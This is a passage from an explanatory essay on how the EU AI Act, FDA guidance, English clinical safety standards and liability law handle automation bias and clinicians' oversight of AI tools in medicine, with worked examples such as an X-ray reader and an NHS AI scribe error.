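Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. Wrong LLM advice still misled the doctors in Pakistan after 20 hours of AI training. A provider could perhaps satisfy the awareness requirement with a page in the manual. The general requirement for effective oversight is more demanding, and a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that users catch the system's errors. Much will depend on the technical standards that turn these articles into tests, and those standards are late.

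Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the hospital must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities if it suspects a serious risk. The requirement to support overseers could be the most useful part of the article. A hospital that halves the time allowed for each film because it has bought an AI reader is arguably failing to support the radiologist overseeing it, though the article doesn't mention staffing or reading times.

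These articles impose no separate duty on the clinician unless she is the deployer. Her obligations come from her employer, her professional regulator and national negligence law.

### Later dates and a softer training duty

The Act's duties for high-risk AI do not yet apply. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is high-risk because of product laws such as those on medical devices. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 9, 14 and 26.

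A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An X-ray reader launched in 2027 could therefore stay on the market unchanged for years. The rule might discourage safety improvements large enough to bring the whole product under the Act.

IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* describes amendments that the European Parliament adopted in March 2026. They would have moved medical devices to a list of products that the AI Act governs mostly indirectly, through each sector's own law. The final text moved only machinery, so makers of medical AI will have to comply with both the device rules and the AI Act.

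The European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 because a sector's law already gives equal or better protection. Article 9 is an obvious candidate for devices, since EU device law has its own ranking of risk controls. Article 14 should be harder to set aside, because device law does not mention automation bias and the European Union has ruled out any reduction in the overall level of protection. Article 26 is outside the range, so providers may end up with fewer duties under the Act while hospitals keep all of theirs.

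The Omnibus also rewrote Article 4, on AI literacy, with effect from 27 July 2026. The article covers all AI systems, including chatbots and drafting tools that are not high-risk. It used to require providers and deployers, such as hospitals, to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to help staff develop AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means, which is a duty to make an effort rather than to achieve a result.

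Lawmakers mainly cited the burden on small businesses as the reason for the change. It is also defensible because nobody knows what level of AI literacy, if any, makes clinicians accept fewer wrong answers from AI. But a hospital can now comply by showing staff a video without testing whether they learned from it. Article 26's stricter requirement for competent overseers will eventually fill this gap for the X-ray reader, but Article 4 will remain the Act's only training requirement for a chatbot that is not high-risk.

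### When American rules treat software as a device

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from US device regulation. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information and support a professional's decisions, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. The collapsed-lung reader is a device because it analyses images. An LLM adviser that works from written notes might qualify for the exemption.

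Automation bias helps determine which software qualifies. The 2022 and current (2026) editions of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* define automation bias the same way but draw different consequences from it. Neither edition is legally binding.

| | 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where automation bias matters | In deciding whether the software supports or replaces the clinician's judgement, and whether she can review its basis | Only in deciding whether she can review its basis |
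| A single recommendation | More likely to cause automation bias than a list; the software is a device | The software is still a device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Risk scores | Devices | FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for some, such as long-term heart risk from routine data |
| Urgent decisions | Software is a device | Software is still a device |

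Lawyers disagree about how much it matters that FDA moved the passage on automation bias. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, see little practical effect, because software for urgent decisions was a device before and remains one. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* describes removing automation bias from the test of whether software supports the clinician as widening the uses that escape regulation. For urgent decisions, Gonzalez and Newberger seem to be right. The larger change is in how FDA treats single recommendations and risk scores, where the scope for unregulated software has clearly grown. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that such products may put patients at risk if nobody has properly validated them, and that FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment.

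One of FDA's new examples is software that suggests diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results. It may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. The software itself will often estimate that probability, so an overconfident model will also show a single diagnosis in some cases where it is wrong. A list would remind the doctor that there are alternatives, though it can also mislead her if the right diagnosis isn't on it.

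FDA recommends that developers meet the requirement for independent review by describing the software's purpose, data, methods and test results in plain language, and by having the output flag missing or unexpected data for each patient. The experiments on displays suggest that the general description will do little to help doctors reject wrong answers. The flags are more promising because they differ from case to case.

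The exemption also depends on what the developer intends clinicians to do, so a company could claim it for a tool even if clinicians rarely review its output. FDA notes only that developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their design allows independent review.

### Testing a device on its users

For software that it does regulate as a device, FDA expects much more evidence about users. Its 2016 guidance on human factors, the source of the definition of use error given earlier, sets out a process that runs roughly as follows:

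1. The manufacturer identifies the users, the settings and the critical tasks, meaning those that could cause serious harm if somebody does them wrongly or not at all.
2. It tries out early versions on users and changes the design where they go wrong.
3. It tests the final design in realistic simulated use, with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, who receive only the training that real users would get.
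4. It investigates each use error and close call, asks participants what happened, and decides whether a further change to the design would reduce the risk.

A test with 15 people is enough to reveal common problems but not rare ones. If half of all radiologists would accept a particular miss, the test is almost certain to show it. If only 5% would, there is a 54% chance that at least one of the 15 does (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

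How much the test shows about over-reliance depends on which tasks the manufacturer counts as critical. All 15 radiologists may succeed at opening a film and reading the software's mark, but many may fail to find a collapsed lung that the software missed. The second task is the one that matters to a patient with a collapsed lung, and a manufacturer can test it only by including films that its own product gets wrong. Even then, the test will probably understate over-reliance, because participants who first used the software that morning have not seen the months of correct results that would lead them to trust it.

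### Two safety cases in England

England has two clinical safety standards for health IT, which place similar duties on the manufacturer and the hospital. As issued in 2018, DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to keep a hazard log, appoint a clinical safety officer, and write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument with evidence that the product is safe enough for its intended use. The officer must be a registered clinician with training in risk management. DCB0160 requires the organisation that installs the product to meet the same requirements for its own setting.

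For the software that checks X-rays for collapsed lungs, the manufacturer's log should include the hazard that the software misses a collapse and the radiologist accepts its result, and the measures that reduce this hazard. The hospital's log would add what the manufacturer can't know, such as the backlog of forty films, or a ward where staff X-ray most patients lying down. This division suits AI better than a single approval before sale, because the same software can be safe in one hospital and unsafe in another. But a hospital may copy the manufacturer's document instead of examining its own work.

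The standards also cover software that is not a medical device. If a product's intended purpose does make it a device, its maker must also meet the rules of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which since June 2025 have included stricter duties to monitor devices after sale. Clinicians sometimes adopt tools before anyone has completed these steps. NHS England has had to tell organisations to stop using AI scribes that nobody had properly registered, according to the Substack newsletter rationals, in *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It’s Wrong?*

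British rules are about to change. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its report on 10 September 2026, and Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the government will accept all 44 recommendations. In guidance updated the same day, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, treats AI as a support for clinical judgement, not a substitute for it, "unless explicitly authorised otherwise". In most cases, then, clinicians are still expected to judge the output themselves.

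### Whether a clinician can be the safeguard

Critics say regulators expect too much of the clinician who oversees an AI tool. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in the BMJ article *Clinician in the loop* that this arrangement moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In their example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool is right.

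Overriding the tool takes more work than agreeing with it and carries more legal risk. Radiologists in the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues seemed to feel this pressure to agree when they believed the AI's result would stay on file. Toro-Tobon objects more broadly that clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention cannot both care for patients and reliably catch a complex system's errors. He also notes that many risk scores and general-purpose LLMs are unregulated, which may leave the clinician as the only safeguard.

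Rattan (2025), in *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?*, adds that human review could start to do harm as AI improves. Rattan advises Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors and dentists in legal cases. A simple calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose a clinician corrects half of a tool's wrong outputs and replaces 1% of its right ones with a wrong decision. If the tool is wrong in 80 of 1,000 cases, she corrects 40 errors and adds about 9. If it is wrong in only 5, she corrects two or three and adds about 10. Her review stops being useful when the tool's error rate falls below

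0.01 / (0.50 + 0.01) = 2%.

The American trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored the doctors using it looks like an early example, but it used written cases, in which somebody had already examined the patient and chosen the relevant facts. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone had no clear lead.

Defenders of human review can also point out that some errors are more serious than others. If each error the clinician corrects is ten times as serious as each one she adds, the break-even error rate in the example falls from 2% to about 0.2%, and few tools are that accurate on ordinary patients. Clinicians also catch things that software misses, as radiologists did in the German screening study.

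Rattan wants to keep the clinician for now because he considers current AI fragile, opaque and open to bias from its training data, and thinks patients need a person to discuss uncertainty with them and obtain their consent. Accountability is another reason to keep the clinician. Sánchez observes that a clinical decision belongs to an identifiable, licensed clinician, while responsibility for an algorithm's output is spread across its developers, the organisations that deploy it and its users.

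EU lawmakers can also reply that their AI Act gives duties to AI makers and hospitals, so it does not leave safety to the clinician alone. This answers much of Toro-Tobon's complaint in principle, but it will do so in practice only if authorities enforce those duties, which they cannot do for medical devices before August 2028.

The dispute is partly about which tools need a clinician to review their output. In 2018 the FDA authorised the retinopathy system to work without one, after a trial that measured the system's own errors on a narrow group of patients. Regulators approve most other tools on the assumption that a clinician will catch some of the errors, and they could ask manufacturers to measure how many clinicians catch.

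### Who pays when the output is wrong

In the summer of 2025, according to rationals, a healthy man in his twenties in London received an invitation to diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. A tool called Annie had summarised his hospital visit for tonsillitis as probable angina, and had added a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, a list of drugs with doses and a hospital that does not exist. The NHS called the episode "a one-off case of human error". The employee who checked the summary had noticed problems but was distracted and saved the original instead of the corrected version. A nurse discovered the mistake when the man came in for a blood test.

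Saving the wrong version was a use error, but the software produced the false diagnosis, and its design let the employee file an uncorrected draft. The manufacturer could address both problems, for example by checking each diagnosis in the summary against the source letter and by blocking the original draft from being filed once an editor has changed it. Calling the episode human error draws attention to the employee, who is probably the person least able to prevent a recurrence.

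An NHS doctor who relies on wrong AI output does not usually pay the damages herself. NHS Resolution confirms that its schemes cover NHS care that involves AI, and notes that the manufacturer may be liable if the system fails or malfunctions. Doctors outside these schemes depend on their own cover. A doctor who is covered can still face a complaint to the General Medical Council, which can restrict or end her right to practise.

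*Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) describes a paper in which Medical Protection calls for reform. Medical Protection warns that a doctor may face a negligence claim for rejecting good AI advice, or may become a "liability sink" for following bad advice, meaning the obvious target for a claim over a system she barely controls. The legal gap is real, although Medical Protection defends doctors against such claims and so has an interest in shifting liability elsewhere.

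Product liability law normally lets an injured patient claim from the maker of a defective product without proving negligence. In England and Wales, courts have held that software is not a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. A legal taskforce has suggested that the Act would cover AI built into an object but generally not standalone AI. AI built into an X-ray machine might therefore be covered when the same AI sold as a separate program is not. The Law Commission plans to review the law. The EU has already revised its rules to count software as a product, and the change applies to products sold from December 2026.

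Who pays compensation for injuries affects how safely companies design their tools. Suppose a redesign would cost a manufacturer £400,000 and prevent ten injuries, each leading to £100,000 in compensation. If the manufacturer had to pay the full £1 million, the redesign would save it money. If hospitals and clinicians paid 80%, the redesign would save the manufacturer only £200,000 in compensation, so it would have no financial reason to make the change. Clinicians would benefit from the redesign but cannot carry it out themselves. They can only check more carefully, which is the least reliable remedy.

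Making the manufacturer pay for everything would cause different problems. The manufacturer might protect itself by having the tool flag nearly every film, which would shift work back to radiologists and teach them to ignore the flags. Hospitals would also have less financial reason to allow enough time for reading films. According to Phillips, the legal taskforce sees an advantage in negligence law because a court can consider who owed the patient a duty and what standard each party should have met. But the patient then has to prove what went wrong inside a system that even its users may not understand. While the law is unsettled, a hospital can require in its purchase contract that the manufacturer pay a share of any compensation and disclose the errors it already knows about.
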